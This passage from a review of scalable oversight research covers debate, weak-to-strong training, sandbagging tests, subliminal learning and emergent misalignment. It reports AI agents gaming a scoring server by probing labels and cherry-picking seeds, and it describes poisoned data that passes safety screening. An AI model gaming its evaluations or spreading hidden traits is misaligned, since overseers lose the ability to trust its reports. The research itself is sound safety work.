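where *L* measures how hard the subject is to learn. Over a long enough run, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a learner could master with *d* mistakes if the judge were perfect, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*.

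If a judge got 1 per cent of 100,000 debates wrong, *k* would be 1,000. With *d* = 10 and a constant of proportionality of 1, the debaters would make 10,000 mistakes, an error rate of 10 per cent. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common they are, but they mean that a judge who is nearly always right won't necessarily produce a model that is.

### Experiments with critics and debates

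Early experiments on debate often hid information from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one that recruited half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges couldn't read. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after consultancy, in which only one side argues, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

That set-up lets a debater help just by quoting the relevant passage. According to Elasky and colleagues, later experiments with models found smaller benefits, or none, when the judge could see all the information. Some of these experiments also made consultancy look worse than it was by forcing the consultant to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

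Elasky and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, a critic running on the same model as the proposer also read the solution and chose whether to agree before the judge decided. In consultancy, there was no critic. The judges saw the whole problem in both cases. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, so the researchers could check whether each verdict was right.

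They scored the judges with macro-F1. For solutions that are actually correct, F1 is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions approved, *FP* the number of wrong ones approved and *FN* the number of correct ones rejected. A second F1 treats wrong solutions in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41, because it scores 82 on the correct solutions and zero on the wrong ones.

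| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

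The two small changes could be due to chance. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judges approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

The gap in general ability didn't predict where debate would help. The debater led the judge by 8.5 points in the first pairing and by 8.7 in the gpt-oss pairing, yet only the first benefited. The benefit seemed to depend on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked much less after a critic had spoken, and tended to report its opinion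 as evidence.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings, and the three that benefited also used the most capable models. They suggest testing both conditions before relying on debate. That would be difficult for a human judge on a fuzzy task, because measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires a set of answers whose quality is already known.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so the experiment is better evidence for written critiques than for debate. The complexity result depends on long exchanges to settle harder problems, but one objection can be enough for these tasks. A faulty program fails on some input, and a wrong puzzle solution may contradict one of the examples. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the reward labels and didn't train a model on them.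 Training could teach the debaters to exploit the judge, just as unaided approval can reward answers that merely look right.

### How far can assistance stretch?

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. They used four games: debate, wargames, backdoor code (hidden flaws in programs) and mafia, a party game about identifying secret opponents. They report that, for a given gap, nested oversight, in which each model oversees a stronger one, succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, success became less likely as the overseen model grew stronger.

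In nested oversight, a weak model that people trust checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model checks the next. Small steps make each check easier, but each step adds another chance to fail.

Elo ratings, which chess players also use, make this trade-off easy to calculate. Engels and colleagues expressed the capability gap in Elo points. In the standard formula, a player rated *g* points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400)). Now suppose the rules favour the overseer by an amount worth 400 points. Its chance of success becomes

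*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*g* − 400)/400))

If the steps are equal and independent, and all of them must succeed, the chain's chance of success is as follows:

| Steps in the chain | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

The best chain here works 58 per cent of the time for the smaller gap and 33 per cent for the larger. These percentages depend on the invented advantage, and real failures may not be independent. Still, the table shows why a chain of assistants can extend human oversight, but not indefinitely. How far it extends depends heavily on the design of the game, because oversight reaches further when the rules favour the overseer more.

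### A model that answers questions about another model

Critics and debaters help judge a particular answer. A developer may also want to know what a model does in general, for example whether it tends to reward hack or sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). In July 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a plan to train a model for such questions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an assistant that turns a question into a short computer program, finds data that fits it and lets a person run the program to check.

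Steinhardt's example program tests for sandbagging in five steps:

1. The assistant proposes a kind of task, such as moderately difficult programming problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks of that kind.
3. The model under study attempts each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
4. Another model rates the skill of each attempt from 0 to 10.
5. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and reports possible sandbagging if the difference exceeds 1.5.

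If the model averaged 7.8 without the label and 5.9 with it, the difference would be 1.9 and the program would report a case. To find sandbagging, the assistant has to predict which kinds of task will give that result.

Transluce wants to train the assistant on a very large number of programs like this, using existing research papers to help generate them. The assistant would see some of a program's outputs and predict the others. Transluce would then use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and finally fine-tune the assistant to handle questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program shows what it outputs. This would avoid many of the labelling errors that limit human supervision.

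The program's output can be correct and still mislead about the original question. In the example, the label might make the model more cautious without the model trying to hide its ability, or the rating model might score a reply as less skilful only because it is shorter. Someone therefore has to judge whether the program measures sandbagging at all. That judgement is narrower and more visible than one about the whole model, but it is still fuzzy.

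Searching also produces false alarms. Suppose each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 20 attempts in each condition, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.63. Even if the label had no effect, the difference would exceed 1.5 by chance about 0.9 per cent of the time. A search through 1,000 kinds of task would then turn up about nine false cases. Running the program again on new tasks would expose nearly all of them.

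Repeating the experiment in this way gives the best reason to trust a positive finding, since it doesn't require trusting the assistant. A negative finding is much harder to confirm. If the assistant reports no sandbagging, it may have failed to think of the right kind of task, and no single program can rule that out. A developer could estimate how often the assistant misses faults by planting known ones in test models and counting how many it finds. That estimate would apply less well to a more capable model whose faults nobody had planted.

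Transluce plans to scale up the assistant in stages, predicting at each stage how well it should perform. Its central hypothesis is that any well-defined question about oversight can take the form of such a program. If so, the approach could also help with the original training decision, because one of Steinhardt's sample questions is whether a model is trying to solve a task or reward hacking.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

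In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute exchange. Each began by stating beliefs the other might reject, and they used the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

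*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky, argues that AI progress won't stop at human level and that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals of their own, which will very probably be the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if developers build such systems with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too capable to trust. This is a serious problem for assisted oversight because the critics and debaters that help a weak judge are themselves AI systems. If they have the wrong goals, the judge may be relying on the systems that most need checking.

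Irving's best reply is that people can set such systems against each other. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving gave the example of Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, and would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber. Nobody of equal skill was working against him. Such a rival could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed, even if no other senator would have spotted it. Similarly, a person might be able to control a more capable model with the help of a second, equally capable model that opposes it, provided that the rules reward exposing deception.

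The companies plan to combine training for good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. Irving thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, which would make evidence from weaker models less informative. An earlier DeepMind project also gave Irving a reason to distrust generalisation. Its model had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving wants governments to slow AI development now while researchers look for better arguments and methods.

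The two therefore disagree less about today's techniques than about whether further research could produce adequate ones in time. Christiano, who worked with Irving on the original debate proposal, holds a view between theirs. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

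The experiments offer some support to each side. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic was the same model as the proposer but still exposed errors that the weaker judge had missed, which is how Irving hopes oversight will work. But nobody had trained those models to deceive the judge, and the tasks had clear answers. The falling success rates in Engels and colleagues' games support Yudkowsky's pessimism about large gaps, though they don't show that every design must fail.

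Obfuscated arguments would test Irving's position more directly. Irving acknowledges that most follow-up experiments have been too weak to detect them, so their absence from the results is only weak evidence that they aren't a problem. A stronger experiment would train debaters to win before a fallible judge, on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge can't easily check. If honest debaters kept winning as both sides became more capable, Irving's position would be considerably more plausible. If dishonest debaters began to win with arguments that an equally capable opponent couldn't refute, a better judge would not be enough to fix the method.

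## Can a strong model learn well from a weaker supervisor's labels?

Critics and debates are meant to make the judge's verdicts more accurate. In weak-to-strong training, developers accept that many verdicts will be wrong and rely on a more capable model to learn the right task from them anyway. Developers could combine the two approaches.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they let a small language model stand in for the person and a larger one for the superhuman model. Their experiment has three steps:

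1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which is roughly the best the student could do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

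PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0. PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling model. If the supervisor were right 78 per cent of the time and the ceiling stayed at 80, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change PGR by 0.5.

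The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred). Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
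|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Above 0.4 for small gaps, near 0 with the smallest supervisors | A chain of intermediate models, each labelling for the next |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra next-token training on the chatbot answers |

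The confidence reward had the largest effect. It reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But no remedy worked on every task, and results were weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

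### Why a student can beat its teacher

The strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, for example, it probably has some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate that the developers want it to report this, and labels with many mistakes can do that if the mistakes follow no pattern.

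Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters by creating sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student couldn't predict them, so it learned the real task and became much more accurate than its labels. When they built a supervisor whose predictions the student could easily reproduce, the student hardly improved on it. When they put the mistakes on the longest examples, the student soon learned to make them too.

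Labels from real weak supervisors fell between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in much simpler networks, where the student corrected wrong labels early on but could get worse with more training.

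Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR on the language questions by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. But the researchers could find that point only by testing the student against the correct answers.

### A theorem about the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to match the supervisor's labels. They call this amount the misfit. For two functions *f* and *g*, let *d*(*f*, *g*) be the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all inputs *x*. If *w* is the weak supervisor, *s* the student and *y* the truth, then

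*d*(*s*, *y*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *y*) − *d*(*s*, *w*)

Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, and the student can represent only rules of the form *y* = *ax*. Training on three weak labels sets *a* to 3, the value that fits them best.

| *x* | Truth | Weak label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The weak labels' squared errors add up to 13 and the misfit to 11. The student's own squared errors add up to 2, which is the difference. The student can't copy the mistake at *x* = 0, because every rule available to it gives 0 there. It partly copies the mistake at *x* = 1, because that mistake looks like a steeper slope. If the supervisor had followed the wrong rule *y* = 3*x* throughout, the student would have matched every label and been no more accurate than the supervisor.

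The geometric proof treats each function as a point and the set of functions the student can represent as a region. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the weak labels. The region must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the truth must lie inside it. The line from the student to the weak labels and the line from the student to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the weak labels by moving slightly towards the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

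The convexity condition holds if developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not if they train the whole network. The basic theorem also assumes that weak labels are unlimited and that error is measured by squared distance. Charikar and colleagues show that a similar result holds, with extra error terms, when labels are limited and the student can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.

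A developer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. Under the theorem, misfit measures improvement if the student can represent the truth, but the developer can't confirm that without correct answers. If the weak labels were perfect and the student couldn't represent them, for example, the misfit would measure how much worse the student was than its teacher.

### Gains in one group and losses in another

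*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives another account of when a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes. The student tends to correct a wrong label if similar examples have right labels, because fitting the mistake would make it less accurate on those examples.

The researchers tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. Among the negative reviews it labelled, the teacher was wrong 11 per cent of the time and the student 4 per cent in the worst of five runs. Among the positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student 35 per cent in its worst run. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference between negative and positive reviews.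 The researchers had also measured how closely the wrongly labelled reviews were connected to correctly labelled ones, and the connection was weaker for positive reviews, as the theory predicts.

More labels don't always help a strong model outperform its weak teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background. The teacher learns from one set of photographs, then labels another for the student. If animals in unusual places make up the same share of both sets, the student will beat the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. The proof covers a simplified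 form of regression, but experiments on real images supported the result. Human experts could cause the same problem if, for example, doctors who had learned from one group of patients labelled scans from another.

### Nine agents look for a better method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents searched for better methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

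Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace, and all shared a forum and a store of code. The workspaces contained no correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student was almost as good as one trained on correct labels. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

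The comparison with human researchers is not quite fair, because they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the held-out test into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. Some of the agents' 0.97 may therefore come from picking the luckiest of many attempts.

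Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data or examining the student's internal workings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, while agents with them reached more than four times. In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas. Different starting points may not always help, since Chen and colleagues' August study found no clear benefit from giving agents five different human ideas.

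### Estimating where the weak labels are wrong

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, tries to work out which weak labels to distrust. Wen and colleagues call it EM Posterior, after expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for estimating hidden quantities in alternating steps. It works like this:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders. Its average preference serves as an initial opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
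2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. The clues are the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's opinion, and whether the two agree. The method has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the strong model's opinions.
3. Combine the opinion and the weak label into a probability that each answer is the better one.
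4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimated error rates, and recalculate. The method does this twice.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If the supervisor prefers answer B, the probability that A is really better is

P(A | says B) = P(A) × P(says B | A) / [P(A) × P(says B | A) + P(B) × P(says B | B)]

Suppose the strong model initially gives A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor says B. The method estimates that, on examples like this one, the supervisor says B 70 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.14), or about 70 per cent, so the new label still leans towards A. If the estimates were 95 and 5 per cent instead, that probability would fall to about 17 per cent, and the method would mostly accept the supervisor's verdict.

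The method depends heavily on the strong model's initial preferences. If those preferences are strong but wrong, the method may replace correct labels with wrong ones. If they are too weak, it corrects few labels. This happened when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods fail in large models, but the project has no positive result at that scale either.

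The agents' methods also transferred unevenly to other tasks. The researchers applied two methods from the chatbot task to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better one reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in code. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate in code.

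### Shortcuts to a high score

The researchers had avoided mathematics and code for the main search because the agents kept finding ways to score well on them without learning anything from the weak labels. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student always choose that answer. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct.

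Other tricks exploited the scoring server. For each of the five test items they were least sure about, the agents changed their prediction, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They also trained the student repeatedly with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance variation), kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

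Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the team fixed the old ones. Limiting submissions worked only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Even a test on data from another source could miss a shortcut, because the same pattern sometimes appeared there. The researchers recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, as they did for the transfer results. That would catch a shortcut that works on only one kind of data, but it still requires correct answers for the new data.

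### Are a small model's mistakes like a person's?

The analogy between small models and human supervisors is weakest on how easily a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, so a superhuman one would probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The students in these experiments had not been trained on comparable examples of small models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the supervisor's label into every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence reward. Human mistakes would be harder to copy than a label written into the question, but the test shows that the encouraging results depended on copying being difficult.

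The students had also read many human answers to similar questions, while superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text. An experiment with images partly addresses this objection. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a student that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out some abilities that a model never saw demonstrated.

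A strong model trained on human labels does not automatically see past the mistakes in them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) offers evidence of this from real human labels. It describes a method that trains a model on labels the model generates itself and selects for consistency with one another. On three tasks (checking mathematical solutions, judging truthfulness and comparing chatbot answers), this worked better than training on cred workers' labels and about as well as training on correct labels. On tasks where models were already far better than people, it also brought out significantly more of their ability than training on human labels did.

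That comparison doesn't show whether human mistakes are easier to copy than a small model's. A fairer test would be to train the same student once on labels from people and once on equally accurate labels from a small model. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar test, in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results looked the same.

### The missing ground truth

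Calculating PGR requires correct answers both to score the student and to train the ceiling model. In the April study, the correct answers also guided the search, because the agents used PGR scores to decide which ideas to keep. If people were supervising a model that exceeded them, nobody would have those answers. The agents would have no score to raise, and the researchers couldn't tell a method that worked from one that copied human mistakes.

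Burns and colleagues deliberately used ground truth to study the problem before it arises. Anthropic likewise chose a task with an objective score so that agents could make measurable progress. It hopes that a method which works across many such tasks could later train agents to judge work that has no clear test of success, including the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on the method transferring to tasks where nobody can measure whether it has. The researchers found the failures on code and with Claude Sonnet 4 only because they could score the results.

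Tests on tidy datasets may also make transfer look easier than it is. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examined methods that train a model without labels or with labels only for easy examples. Every method did worse when the data contained a feature more conspicuous than the truth, and many were overconfident on questions of value. The paper warns that when a developer has no correct labels, such failures "could happen silently".

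Developers can measure some warning signs of a student model's errors without knowing the correct answers. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the student was confidently wrong and its supervisor was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it doesn't require any intention to deceive. One such warning sign is the variance of the student's confidence scores, which was more strongly associated with these errors than the other statistics they compared. But they found this association using human preferences as ground truth, so they could not test whether it would hold for a model whose judgement was better than those people's.

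## Can people judge a training decision by reading the data?

A strong model can learn its supervisor's mistakes along with the task, so developers would like to catch such problems before training begins. They could do this by reading the data if models learned only what their examples show. Since 2025, however, several experiments have found models learning things that a reader could not see in the examples or would not have expected from them.

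### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the main experiment, which used two copies of one model:

1. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers.
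2. They discarded any output that referred to the preference.
3. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Preferences also passed from teacher to student through computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. When the teacher was broadly misaligned, its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

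Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary prose. They told a teacher model that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed possible hints. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction. The difference was almost as large, 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. But only two of the five animals tested showed a strong effect, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

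### Why the starting model matters

The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the lists don't contain a clue that any reader could learn to spot, since a different model should be able to use such a clue too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, restates it: if the two models share their starting parameters, a training step on any teacher output moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to it. Suppose the teacher acquired its preference through a small change in its parameters, Δ. Let *J* describe how strongly each parameter affects the output on some unrelated task. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, and training the student to copy it pushes the student's parameters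 in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this push by the teacher's own change gives

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the push never points away from the teacher.

For example, a model might have two parameters, which affect the unrelated output with strengths 2 and 1. If the teacher's change was (3, −1), the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so training pushes the student by 5 × (2, 1), or (10, 5). The product of this push with the teacher's change is 30 − 5 = 25, which is positive, so the student moves toward the teacher. In a student with different starting parameters, the strengths might be −1 and 1. The same difference of 5 would push that student by (−5, 5), and the product would be −20, so it would move away from the teacher.

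Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits, but it also had spare outputs that were not used in this training. A student with the same starting parameters was trained only to copy those spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified digits well above chance without having trained on any.

The theorem shows that a trait can pass between models but not how much of it will, and in language models the amount varies widely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the model's numbers. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. The shift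 affects both what the model says about animals and which numbers it chooses, but the effect on numbers is specific to that model, which would explain why other models rarely learn the preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added parameters. In one experiment, a student model answered "wolves" 50 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, when training and testing used the same opening instructions. Without those instructions at test time, the figure was 13 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. Later work found it with full training in another model, though it usually faded as training continued. The experiments therefore show that reading the data can fail completely, but not how often it fails in commercial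 training.

Automated loops may give hidden traits another way to spread. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a judge model's trait can reach a student that trains only on its own answers and the judge's scores. A person who read every answer would see no text written by the judge.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Sometimes a reader can see exactly what behaviour the data demonstrates and still fail to predict the result of training on it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of broad change after narrow training.

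*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the experiment. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the request gave a harmless educational reason for wanting it. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect. One explanation is that undisclosed flaws suggest a malicious author, and that training on them strengthens a harmful character the model could already imitate.

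The effect doesn't always appear. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, produced it in every model they tested, using deliberately bad advice on subjects such as careers. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. A reviewer who knew about the effect would still have trouble predicting whether a given dataset would cause it in a given model.

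In later work the individual examples were harmless. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes one dataset, now a standard test case for emergent misalignment, in which each answer is innocuous but the answers jointly match Adolf Hitler's biography. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names that had fallen out of use since the nineteenth century. The model then began to respond like someone from that century on other subjects. A careful person who read all of either dataset might notice the pattern, but someone checking items one at a time would have no reason to reject any. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

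### The same examples in a different mixture

A correct prediction about what a model will learn from one set of examples may fail once other data is added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a student model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

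Extra training can't explain the change. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German answers, and training on twenty times as many such lists produced at most 4 per cent. The type of added data also mattered, since the German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the first dataset, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so either could account for the teacher's peculiarity. The task is the more prominent feature, and training links the trait mainly to that. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing number lists, so the trait stays out of sight. The clean lists include the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when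 someone mentions the name is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qC*))

*P* is the number of Michael's lists, *C* is the number of clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble Michael's, from 0 to 1. The constants *c* and *a* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the name and to the task, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (*c* = 1,500 and *a* = 50) and closely matched examples (*q* = 1), 5,000 of Michael's lists alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists raises *L* to 0.76.

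The formula doesn't explain some results. For instance, one model learned the trait without clean data when it had at least 50,000 of Michael's lists. Most of the experiments used small models and data made for the purpose, but the pattern recurred with old bird names, with an image classifier and, more weakly, with examples of reward hacking.

These results suggest a more careful definition of what a reviewer is trying to judge. The effect of a subset *A* is the difference it makes to a particular model *M*, given the rest of the training data *R*:

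effect of *A* = behaviour of *M* trained on *R* and *A* − behaviour of *M* trained on *R*

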